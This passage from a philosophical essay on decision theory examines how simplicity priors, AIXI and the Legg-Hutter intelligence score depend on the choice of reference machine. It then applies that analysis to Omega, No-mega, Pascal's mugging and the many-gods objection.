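This method improves on dominance by taking the size of the losses into account. In the second row, it clearly favors FDT, while dominance gives no verdict. But it ignores how likely the problems are, so a single far-fetched case can decide the ranking. In the third row, CDT wins by $1,000 because of Revenge, even if Revenge is a million times rarer than Newcomb's problem. Someone could also reverse the result by inventing a case with larger sums of money, and unless we limit the stakes, there is no largest shortfall to compare.

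The method's results also depend on what counts as a shortfall. The table compares how much money the followers of each theory take home. CDT's defenders would instead count only the money followers leave in the boxes, and by that measure the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem loses nothing and the one-boxer falls $1,000 short.

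## Universal agents and the choice of reference machine

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* scores FDT and CDT on five problems, using problems and weights that its author chose. A more ambitious score would include every environment that a computer could simulate and weight each one by the length of its description. Nobody would then have to decide whether to include Newcomb's Revenge or how much weight to give it. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so different languages would give different weights.

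### Weighting environments by program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives the example of a trillion 0s, which a very short program can print by looping. Most strings of that length have no pattern, so no program much shorter than the string can print them. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that computes how the environment responds to an agent's actions.

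The program has to run on a particular computer, called the reference machine. This machine must be universal, meaning that it can simulate any other computer given a suitable program.

Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior in the 1960s. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program for the reference machine, a particular n-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A string's probability under the Solomonoff prior is the total probability of all the programs that print it. The shortest program contributes most, so this total is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the string's complexity.

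Hutter used this prior to define AIXI, an idealized agent that gives some weight to every computable environment, adjusts the weights as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

Legg and Hutter use the same weights to score agents:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

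The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ. AIXI has the highest possible score if the score and AIXI use the same reference machine.

Suppose there are only two environments. In one, pressing the left button earns 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, and so on, while the right button earns nothing. In the other, the buttons are reversed. On some reference machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 10 and 12 bits long, so their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. A learner presses left first, then switches to the right button if left earned nothing.

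| Agent | Reward if left pays (10 bits) | Reward if right pays (12 bits) | Score × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Always presses right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learner | 1 | 1/2 | 4.5 |

Legg and Hutter also discuss a hostile environment. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After a few rounds, yes seems the obvious answer, but the questioner will shoot you if you say it in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent person who didn't notice the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, and want a test that rewards such reasoning on average, even if the reasoning sometimes fails.

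Their score suggests a reply to the anti-predictor objection. A program for the version with the gun has to include the usual rule, the exception and the number 13, so it will normally be longer than one for the version without the gun. Hostile environments exist, but those that add an exception to a simple rule get less weight. The reply depends on accepting simplicity as a guide. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure performance across a wide range of environments but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

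### What changing the machine can do

Let U and V be two universal machines. Some program q makes V simulate U. If we put q in front of any program for U, the result runs on V, so a string's complexity on V exceeds its complexity on U by at most the length of q. The same argument works in the other direction. There is therefore a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on the string, such that

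|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every string x. This is the invariance theorem, and *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) sketches a proof.

*Universal Intelligence* concludes that complexity is nearly independent of the reference machine, since c, the most that a change of machine can add to or take off a shortest program, should be small for reasonable machines. A difference of a thousand bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. It matters much more for an environment's weight, which halves with each bit added to its shortest program. If a change of machine adds c bits to one environment's program and takes c bits off another's, the ratio between their weights changes by a factor of 2ᶜ × 2ᶜ = 4ᶜ, which is about a million for c = 10.

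In the example with the buttons, changing the length of each program by two bits is enough to change the ranking. On a machine where the programs for the two environments are 12 and 10 bits long instead of 10 and 12, the agent that always presses right moves from last place to first, with 4. The learner gets 3, and the agent that always presses left gets 1.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) rescales each machine's weights to add up to 1 and derives the same limit of 4ᶜ on how much one environment's weight can change between machines, but notes that such constants may be large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives an extreme example. He takes a string of a million random bits, which an ordinary machine would give a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), and defines a new machine that prints this string when its program is the single digit 0. When a program starts with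 1, the new machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is therefore also universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half.

A bad reference machine does limited harm if we only want to predict. When a sequence could be generated by a computer, a predictor using the Solomonoff prior makes at most some fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity in mistakes. The wrong machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, which stops mattering with enough data. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), people who work on the theory therefore prove theorems that hold for every universal machine. If decision theorists did the same, they would keep only the rankings of policies that are the same on every machine, and there would be very few of these.

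### The threat of endless zero reward

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a universal prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow that policy unless its prospects are already very poor.

The construction scales future reward to lie between 0 and 1, and has three steps:

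1. Take an ordinary universal prior and let ξ be the forecast it makes by averaging over all computable environments. For any actions the agent might take, ξ gives the probabilities of the observations and rewards that would follow.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves just as ξ forecasts while the agent keeps to the chosen policy. As soon as the agent deviates, ν gives a reward of 0 and continues to do so forever.
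3. Choose a small number ε and combine the two, with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ. The combined prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, because ξ does.

Suppose ε is 0.01. Then ν has a hundred times the weight of ξ, and AIXI is about 99% sure that any deviation from the policy will earn it nothing. In the remaining 1% of cases, deviating earns at most 1, so its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so.

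Experience won't change this as long as AIXI keeps to the policy, because ν and ξ then predict exactly the same observations. AIXI could test the threat only by deviating.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half. If AIXI repeatedly chooses among slot machines, the prior can keep it on any machine that pays something. Leike and Hutter mention one exception, that AIXI does succeed at prediction if it maximizes only its next reward.

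The environment ν closely resembles an anti-predictor. It makes every policy except one fail, and someone could just as well write an environment that punishes the favored policy. Unlike No-mega, ν does not need to predict anything, since it responds only after the agent deviates. Its rewards depend only on what the agent does, so we cannot dismiss it as an unfair test that inspects the agent's reasoning or punishes agents for using a particular theory.

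This example also shows that updating on observations gives less protection than it might seem. An agent can drop the hypothesis that a god rewards her for avoiding apples if that hypothesis predicts her observations badly. But ν predicts them as well as ξ does, so she could update perfectly and still obey an empty threat all her life.

### Every policy has an environment that favors it

Ranking policies by dominance would avoid the choice of reference machine, because it does not weight environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so dominance cannot rank policies there.

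To see why, suppose that some rival does at least as well as policy π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose differently after some sequence of observations and rewards. Some environment first produces this sequence, then gives the agent a reward of 1 on every later turn if its next action is the one π would choose, and 0 otherwise. π does better than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment".

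A program for this environment only has to store a finite sequence and one action. It exists even if no computer could follow all of π, and it is simple enough that excluding complicated environments would not help much. Dominance therefore cannot rule out any policy, including the policy of doing nothing. The result is in one respect less damaging to decision theories than to policies, because people who compare decision theories usually tell the agent how the payoffs work, whereas here the agent is not told what the crucial action will lead to.

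With a fixed machine, the Legg-Hutter score does rank policies. No policy can score exactly 0 or exactly 1, because some environments always give the maximum reward and others never give any. Within those limits, Leike and Hutter show how far a change of machine can move the scores:

| What stays fixed | What changes | Result, for any ε above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The score's machine | The machine that AIXI uses | AIXI can score within ε of the lowest possible score |
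| AIXI | The score's machine | AIXI can score ε or less, while the best policy scores at least 1 − ε |
| Any policy that a computer could follow | The score's machine | The policy can score within ε of the highest possible score |

The first result uses the dogmatic prior to make AIXI follow a policy that scores very badly. The second puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. This is much like Skalse's boxes, with AIXI as the target. If that weight is 0.999, every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so the score is in effect a single test case, even though it formally covers every computable environment.

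The invariance theorem only weakly limits these changes. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, an agent's score on one machine is at least 2⁻ᶜ times its score on the other. So if c is 10 and an agent scores 0.9 on one machine, the theorem guarantees a score of only about 0.0009 on the other.

For agents with a limited lifetime, there is a universal machine on which all policies tie. Suppose that an agent has two buttons and lives for m turns. Every program for this machine starts with m extra bits, one for each turn, and a 1 swaps the two buttons on that turn. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to its expected reward. A simplicity prior based on this machine therefore produces the same tie as the no-free-lunch theorems. The machine is odd because all its programs are longer than m bits, and the proof doesn't apply if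 the agent lives for more than m turns.

### Equal weight for rewards and punishments

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural and ask what properties a better machine would have. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose symmetry between rewards and punishments. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and pair each environment with a copy in which every reward has the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if the shortest programs for an environment and its copy always have the same length.

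They show how to convert an ordinary universal machine into a symmetric one. Each program for the new machine starts with an extra bit, written POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as before. After NEG, it runs the same program but reverses the signs of the rewards, both in those it gives out and in the record of past rewards that it reads. Every program for an environment is therefore matched by one of equal length for the negated environment.

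It follows that if an agent scores s, the agent that treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards scores −s. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same in an environment and its copy, so the copy cancels any reward it earns by luck. Its score therefore equals its own negative and must be 0.

For example, suppose an environment lasts two turns and pays 0.5 each time the agent presses left. An agent that always presses left earns 1 there and loses 1 in the negated copy, for a total of 0. An agent that starts with left but switches after a loss also earns 1 in the original. In the copy it loses 0.5, switches to right, and loses nothing more, so its total is 0.5.

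In the no-free-lunch proof, every policy tied because the agent could not tell the paired environments apart. Here the agent can tell them apart by their rewards, so only agents that ignore the rewards have to tie. The symmetry therefore gives a reason to treat all blindly repetitive policies alike, whichever action they repeat.

But it doesn't ensure that sensible learners score well. Consider another environment with two turns, where the first press of left earns 0.1, a second press costs 1, and the right button does nothing. Three agents all begin by pressing left:

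| Agent's second move | Original | Negated copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses left again whatever happens | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Repeats left after a reward, switches after a loss | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Switches after a reward, repeats left after a loss | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

If a symmetric machine gave nearly all its weight to this pair, the agent that returns to whatever hurt it would outscore the agent that learns normally. Alexander and Hutter use a symmetric machine under which an agent's score depends almost entirely on one contrived environment and its copy to show that no program can always determine whether an agent's score is positive. Symmetry balances each environment against its negation but does not determine how much weight each pair should get.

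They also suggest, as an exercise, machines on which renaming the actions doesn't change an environment's complexity. This would remove any bias towards a particular action. But the renaming has to be the same on every turn. If it can vary from turn to turn, and a machine treats every such renaming as equally likely, the result is the machine on which all policies tie.

### The search for a natural machine

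Müller hoped to find natural weights for the machines themselves. He observed that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. His odd machine needs one extra digit to simulate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to simulate the odd one. He therefore imagined a random walk in which a machine reads a random digit, becomes whatever machine that digit makes it simulate, and then reads another. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time on each machine, those shares could serve as weights.

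No such shares exist for the set of all machines. Müller proved this by constructing an endless series of machines, each more likely than the last to turn into the next, so that the walk may never come back. The walk does settle down for some smaller sets of machines, but none of these sets is the natural choice, because renaming all the outputs produces another set that is just as good. He argues that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on a machine will face this ambiguity. A renaming that swapped the descriptions of a predictor and an anti-predictor would also swap their weights.

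One could instead accept only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs. This would exclude Müller's example, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone still has to choose the standard. The limit on program length might also exclude complicated dogmas but allow simple ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine with the dogmatic prior can simulate the ordinary one with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or about 7 bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the program mainly has to describe the chosen policy, ε and the ordinary machine, so it can be short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

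Averaging over all the machines doesn't avoid the choice either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, considers a weighted mixture of the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines, with some weight on every machine. Young proves that such mixtures give exactly the same set of priors as single machines do. Different weights give different mixtures, so we would have to choose the weights instead of a machine.

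*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends that everyone agree on a reference machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people can expect each other to settle on. The constants in the paper's results would then be small, and people could still write programs in whatever language they liked. This seems a reasonable convention for stating theorems about prediction. It would also let two philosophers calculate the same score for a decision theory, at least in principle. But their agreement would not be evidence that an agent is likely to meet the environments that have short programs on that machine.

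### Exploring more than the prior recommends

An agent that explored enough would eventually discover that the threat in the dogmatic prior was false. AIXI explores only when its prior makes the information seem worth the reward it would give up, so a bad prior can prevent the experiments that would correct it.

We could therefore require that an agent's performance approach the best possible in whatever computable environment it is in. This standard, called asymptotic optimality, is defined without a reference machine. Its strong form requires the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best policy's to shrink to zero. No agent achieves this in every computable environment. The weak form requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. AIXI fails to meet this form too, but BayesExp, a Bayesian agent to which Tor Lattimore added extra exploration, meets it with any reference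 machine.

Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. To meet it, BayesExp has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard also compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's present position. If an agent walks into a trap where every policy earns nothing, it counts as optimal from then on because no policy could do better. Rachel's defense of two-boxing relied on a similar standard.

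Exploration is safer if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. In a class of environments that allow this, a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon keeps growing meets even the strong standard. The prior matters most where a mistake is permanent or the agent gets only one chance, as in most thought experiments about predictors. Nesov's Omega plays only once, so the agent can't use a guarantee about the long run to decide whether to hand over the $100.

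### Environments that read the agent's policy

AIXI's environments respond to its actions but cannot read its policy. A rule that pays $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both resembles Newcomb's problem, but it is an ordinary environment that AIXI could learn by playing repeatedly. In counterfactual mugging, however, when the coin lands heads, no record of the agent's actual actions shows what it would have done on tails. A prior over AIXI's environments therefore gives no weight to Omega or No-mega as Nesov and Caspian describe them.

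*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) adds the missing cases. Its extended environments take the agent as an input and can simulate what it would do in any situation. Its score has the same form as the Legg-Hutter score but sums over extended environments. An extended environment must treat two programs alike if they would always choose the same actions. Payoffs can therefore depend on an agent's whole policy but not on the theory or code behind it, which matches the widest of the three definitions of a fair problem.

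In Tempting Button, an example from Alexander and colleagues, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. It gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed one and gains 1 if it would not have. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn, and never pushing averages 0.5. Alexander and colleagues tried four standard learning programs, which averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. As in counterfactual mugging, the best policy depends on how common each situation is. If the button appeared on more than half of the turns, always pushing would be better.

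Programs that learn a value for each action have a more general difficulty with such problems. Bell and colleagues (2021) found that if rewards depend on the policy, these programs cannot settle on a policy that stops looking best once they have adopted it, and they may never reach the best one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result and implements an alternative for small Newcomb-like problems, an agent that plans for the worst case over a set of probability distributions. Such an agent relies less on a single prior, but someone still has to choose the set.

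The extended score also depends on the reference machine. Alexander and colleagues describe two agents that act alike in every situation either of them could reach, but would act differently in one that neither could reach. They always get the same Legg-Hutter score, but their extended scores differ if the reference machine gives almost all the weight to an environment that rewards them according to what they would do in the unreachable situation.

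A further problem is that no computable environment could contain a full simulation of AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the world on the screen but is not part of it. They examine the most direct fix, which is to have the agent use the Solomonoff prior to predict its actions and observations jointly. Each action is then evidence about the program that produces both, and the agent reasons roughly as EDT recommends.

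This variant can fail in very simple environments. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, it never reliably learns that each reward is a copy of the action before it. No computer could generate such a sequence, and they do not know whether the agent would produce one by its own choices. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns every deterministic environment.

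They think more highly of an approach that gives both the agent and its environments access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The agent then belongs to the class of things it can model. This solves the grain of truth problem from game theory, in which each player's prior must give some weight to the others' actual strategies, even though the others are also reasoning about that player. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the problem for players who do not know each other's strategies.

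*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses such oracles to define agents whose priors range over whole universes, including the agent itself. These agents learn about others by considering their own choices, so two identical copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The correlation between them does not have to be stipulated, because a simplicity prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents. Such a universe has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, since part of the program can serve for both.

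This lets the prior include predictors that model the agent, and it somewhat shortens their descriptions because they can share the agent's code, but anti-predictors can share that code too. Meulemans and colleagues also start from a Solomonoff prior, so the relative weights of predictors and anti-predictors still depend on the choice of reference machine.

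## Are anti-predictors less simple than predictors?

The weights in a simplicity prior depend on the reference machine, but an agent deciding whether she would pay Omega mainly needs to know whether Omega is more than about twice as likely as No-mega, which pays people who would refuse. In the comments on the forum post that gave the two beings equal odds, one of UDT's defenders argued that any reasonable prior favors Omega because No-mega takes longer to describe.

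### The argument from description length

The argument has four premises:

1. No-mega pays people according to how they would respond to Omega's offer, so a full description of No-mega has to include that offer.
2. The shortest description of No-mega is therefore longer than the shortest description of Omega.
3. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight.
4. The difference in length is large enough to outweigh any difference in what the two beings pay.

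If all four claims are true, paying is the better policy. The argument uses only the weights the agent had before she met anyone, so it suits UDT.

The defender began by supposing that Omega and No-mega each take 1,000 bits to describe. But a being like No-mega could base its payments on what people would do in any situation, and it affects this decision only if that situation is the meeting with Omega. Describing both No-mega and that meeting would take 2,000 bits, which would make this No-mega 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than Omega.

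The post's author objected that No-mega might predict the agent's response without simulating the meeting, just as people can predict what many programs will do without running them. The defender replied that the method makes no difference, because the description must still specify what No-mega is reasoning about. The defender then suggested a smaller gap of 100 bits.

The author also worried that the same reasoning would let the agent ignore heads once she had seen tails. The defender answered that heads and tails have equal weight, whereas No-mega has far less weight than Omega. This gives a UDT agent a reason to disregard No-mega that doesn't apply to heads.

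### How many bits are enough

Suppose No-mega's description is d bits longer than Omega's and No-mega pays R dollars. Paying Omega is the better policy if

4,950 × 2ᵈ > R.

When No-mega pays $10,000, the most that Omega ever pays, d has to exceed log₂(10,000/4,950), or about 1.01. One extra bit is slightly too few, because half of $10,000 is $50 more than $4,950, but two are more than enough.

| Extra bits in No-mega's description | How many times likelier Omega is | No-mega reward above which she should refuse |
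|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $4,950 |
| 1 | 2 | $9,900 |
| 2 | 4 | $19,800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about $5.1 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about $5.2 billion |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about $6 × 10³³ |

A gap of 100 bits would therefore outweigh any sum of money that anyone could actually pay. But the defender offered that figure as an illustration and elsewhere guessed several hundred bits, and nobody in the discussion wrote out the two programs. When the rewards are similar, a difference of a bit or two decides the answer, so the defender needs a good reason to think that No-mega's description is longer at all.

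### Whether No-mega needs a longer program

Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't distinguish No-mega from Omega as clearly as it seems to. When the coin lands heads, Omega also predicts how the agent would respond to a request it never makes. So Omega's program must contain the offer, a way of predicting the agent, and a rule for paying her. No-mega's program needs the same parts, except that its rule pays her for refusing. It must still describe the coin as part of the offer, but it doesn't have to toss one or collect $100.

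On this accounting, No-mega's program could be a few bits longer or shorter than Omega's. The 2,000-bit figure is too high because it counts the code for predicting people twice, although one program could use the same code for both purposes.

Other anti-predictors can be described without mentioning Omega. One example is a being that pays anyone who would never give money to a stranger. Its description doesn't have to include a coin or an offer, so it might well be shorter than Omega's. If it were ten bits shorter, this being would have 1,024 times Omega's weight, and refusing Omega would be the better policy if the being paid more than $4.83. Demski's lizards, who reward agents for updating, are another example.

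A being that pays people who wouldn't give money to strangers gives only some agents a reason to refuse Omega. Someone who would give a dollar to a beggar has already lost the reward, so she has no such reason. The opposite being, which pays people who *would* give money to strangers, also has a short description. But a defender of paying has to consider such beings as well as Omega and No-mega, because Premise 1 covers only anti-predictors whose rules mention Omega.

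A further problem is that a program under the Solomonoff prior has to produce the agent's own observations, and a short description of a world may omit most of the information needed to do that. For example, a short program can list every string of 1,000 bits, but picking out one particular string takes about 1,000 bits more. Similarly, a short program might run a universe that contains both Omegas and No-megas, but need many more bits to specify which inhabitant is the agent.

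Suppose it takes the same number of bits to pick out each inhabitant of that universe. If a thousand times as many of them meet No-mega as meet Omega, the agent is a thousand times as likely to meet No-mega. The length of each being's description no longer matters, because the universe's laws produce them both. Premise 2 could be true of the two beings considered separately, and the agent could still learn little from it about which one to expect.

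The gap also depends on the reference machine. If changing the machine can alter each program's length by up to 50 bits, about six characters of ordinary computer text, it could eliminate a gap of 100 bits by lengthening one program and shortening the other. If the gap is only a few bits, a language with a built-in word for "refuses" might reverse it.

The argument would be persuasive if No-mega's description were hundreds of bits longer on every machine anyone would think of using. I doubt it is that much longer on all of them, since the two programs share most of their parts.

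### Rewards that outgrow the penalty

No fixed gap in description length is enough if No-mega's reward can be as large as we like. Suppose that No-mega's description is 100 bits longer than Omega's, and we raise its reward from $10,000 to something worth 10¹⁰⁰ dollars to the agent. Specifying the larger reward might take another 50 bits. With a 150-bit gap, the agent should refuse if No-mega's reward is worth more than about 7 × 10⁴⁸ dollars, so it should refuse here.

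*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) used the same structure to raise a general problem for simplicity priors. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. Short notation can express the number, but writing it out in full would take far more material than the universe contains. The stranger's story is complicated and so has a very low probability, but the number of deaths is so large that the expected harm is still enormous. Yudkowsky was sure he shouldn't hand over the money, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

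One solution is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. If nothing could be worth more to the agent than a trillion dollars, a gap of 28 bits would be enough to make her pay Omega. Legg and Hutter's score for universal agents has such a limit, because they count only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that such a limit is hard to choose. If it is too high, a mugger can still exploit the agent. If it is too low, an immortal agent might one day reach it, find every further action equally worthless, and starve.

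The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the claim that you are one of them should become less probable as that number grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that this has odd consequences elsewhere. If trillions of future people will live with the results of climate policy, we would have to start with a probability of about one in trillions that we can affect the climate. Hanson's penalty also does little about No-mega, because No-mega's reward goes to the agent alone.

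*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* recommends a prior inversely proportional to the promised reward. One of its reasons is that, under other rules, a mugger could change the agent's answer by splitting a request for $20 into 2,000 requests for a penny. Under this prior, a No-mega that pays ten times as much is a tenth as likely, so a larger reward doesn't increase the expected payoff.

But there could be a No-mega for every size of reward. If each adds the same amount to the value of refusing, their total is infinite, and refusing has the higher expected value whatever the weight on Omega. To prevent this, the weights on the No-megas would have to shrink faster than the rewards grow. Under a simplicity prior they don't, because some huge numbers have very short descriptions. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that, for one class of unbounded utility functions, no act has a defined expected utility for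 an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis.

The fourth premise is therefore safe only for agents who care about a limited range of outcomes, or whose priors penalize large rewards as well as long descriptions.

### Cancelling one imagined being with another

The argument that opposing beings cancel out works even if No-mega is likely, as long as its opposite is equally likely. One commenter called this opposite Yes-mega, a being that pays $10,000 to anyone who *would* pay Omega.

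A simplicity prior doesn't guarantee that Yes-mega and No-mega get equal weight. If we weight each being by its shortest program alone, two beings have either the same weight or weights that differ by at least a factor of two, because program lengths are whole numbers of bits. If Yes-mega's program were one bit longer than No-mega's, Yes-mega would offset only half of No-mega's weight. If No-mega were also as likely as Omega, the remaining half would be just enough to make refusing the better policy, since half of $10,000 is more than $4,950.

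The simplicity and symmetry arguments can support each other. A single extra bit in No-mega's description was not quite enough to make paying the better policy. But if No-mega is one bit longer than Omega and Yes-mega is two bits longer, paying wins easily:

| Being | Weight, relative to Omega | Adds to the value of paying | Adds to the value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | 1 | $4,950 | $0 |
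| No-mega | 1/2 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Yes-mega | 1/4 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Total | | $7,450 | $5,000 |

We could make No-mega and Yes-mega equally simple by choosing a machine on which their programs always have the same length. On Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine, every program starts with a bit that can reverse all the rewards. A similar bit could swap "pay" and "refuse" in the rules that predictors follow.

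But this machine would also give Omega a twin with the same weight. If the swap changes both what the twin says and what it does, the agent can tell them apart and pay only Omega. If the swap changes only what the twin does, the twin lies. It makes the same offer as Omega, but it collects $100 from payers on tails and pays $10,000 on heads to people who would have refused. With this twin, a policy of paying loses $50 on average, and a policy of refusing gains $5,000. The agent should then pay only if Omega is at least about 2% more likely than the lying twin. Since this machine makes them equally likely, the agent should refuse.

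The appeal to simplicity works better against the liar than against No-mega. An honest being's program can generate the announcement from the rule the being follows, while a liar's program needs a second rule for the announcement or an instruction to reverse the first. But if this adds only one bit, the liar is still half as likely as Omega, and the agent needs a much larger difference.

### The many-gods objection

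Philosophers have discussed the same arguments for much longer in debates about Pascal's wager, where the possible reward for believing in God is infinite. The many-gods objection is that other gods might reward other beliefs. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did.

Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* separates an ambitious form of the objection from a modest one. Both use a god who saves atheists and annihilates everyone else. In the ambitious form, this god only has to be possible. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so disbelief is as good a bet as belief.

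Duncan rejects this with an example about two lottery tickets. The first wins unless a particular ball out of a million is drawn, and the second wins only if that ball is drawn. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, but it would be foolish not to prefer the first. He therefore replaces the infinite reward with an arbitrarily large finite one. Then, for all practical purposes, Christian belief is a better bet than disbelief if and only if a god who favors Christians is more probable than one who favors skeptics.

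Duncan accepts the modest form, in which nobody can tell which of the two gods is more probable. He thinks that scripture is very weak evidence for the god who favors Christians. But a god who withholds evidence seems less unjust if he rewards people for respecting the lack of it than if he rewards them for believing anyway. Duncan doesn't claim that the two gods are equally likely, but he doubts that anyone could weigh these considerations precisely enough, so he concludes that the wager gives no answer.

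The anti-predictor objection also has an ambitious and a modest form. In the ambitious form, the objector claims that the mere possibility of No-mega makes Omega's offer worthless, which is wrong because the probabilities matter. The modest objection is that nobody knows whether Omega is twice as likely as No-mega. With $10,000 at stake on each side, an agent needs much less precision than Duncan's believer, who has to detect the slightest difference between two tiny probabilities. The agent's position becomes more like the believer's as the imagined rewards grow. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the mugger. It is easy to argue that infinite rewards cancel, but when the rewards are finite and huge, any small mismatch in the probabilities determines which choice is better.

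The lying Omega also has a religious counterpart in Michael Martin's "perverse master" (1983), a god who might punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* cites Martin's example.

The philosophers William Lycan and George Schlesinger tried to choose among the gods by the standards scientists use to choose among theories that fit the same data. *Betting on God* (1999) argues that their strategy fails and that simplicity won't help, although it offers another solution. One difficulty is deciding which god is simplest. A perfectly good god may seem simple because perfection has no arbitrary limits, but a god who needn't be good has one fewer requirement. Comparing the simplicity of Omega and No-mega by intuition, without programs to measure, has the same weakness.

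### When to assume equal weights

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives a useful test for when imagined possibilities cancel. She starts with the worry that even a trivial act has enormous effects nobody can foresee. Helping an old lady across the road changes who meets whom and when, so it changes which children people conceive, and one of those children's descendants might become a dictator.

Greaves denies that such effects actually cancel. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others, their total tends to move further from zero as they accumulate. Likewise, if each of a million hidden beings had an even chance of being No-mega or Yes-mega, one kind would typically outnumber the other by several hundred or more. But the agent has no idea which kind is more common, so the excess gives her no reason to prefer either policy.

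According to Greaves, the agent's expectations cancel. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is a precise and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we should give such counterparts equal probability.

In complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives may affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, and having them on both sides doesn't make the two conclusions equally likely.

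If all we know is that No-mega rewards people who refuse to pay Omega and Yes-mega rewards people who pay, the two seem to be exact counterparts. Omega and No-mega are not, because only Omega tosses a coin and asks for money. So ignorance alone doesn't justify the forum post's equal odds for Omega and No-mega.

Equal odds also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, retells an example from John Maynard Keynes about a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. With no further information, we might give each country a probability of one third. But if we describe the same options as France and the British Isles, France gets one half. The same thing happens with predictors:

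| Possibilities given equal odds | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Omega; No-mega | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| Omega; No-mega; Yes-mega | about $4,983 | about $3,333 |
| Omega; Yes-mega; a No-mega that introduces itself; a No-mega that pays in secret | about $3,738 | $5,000 |

The agent should refuse on the first list, pay on the second and refuse on the third, although she has learned nothing about these beings between one list and the next.

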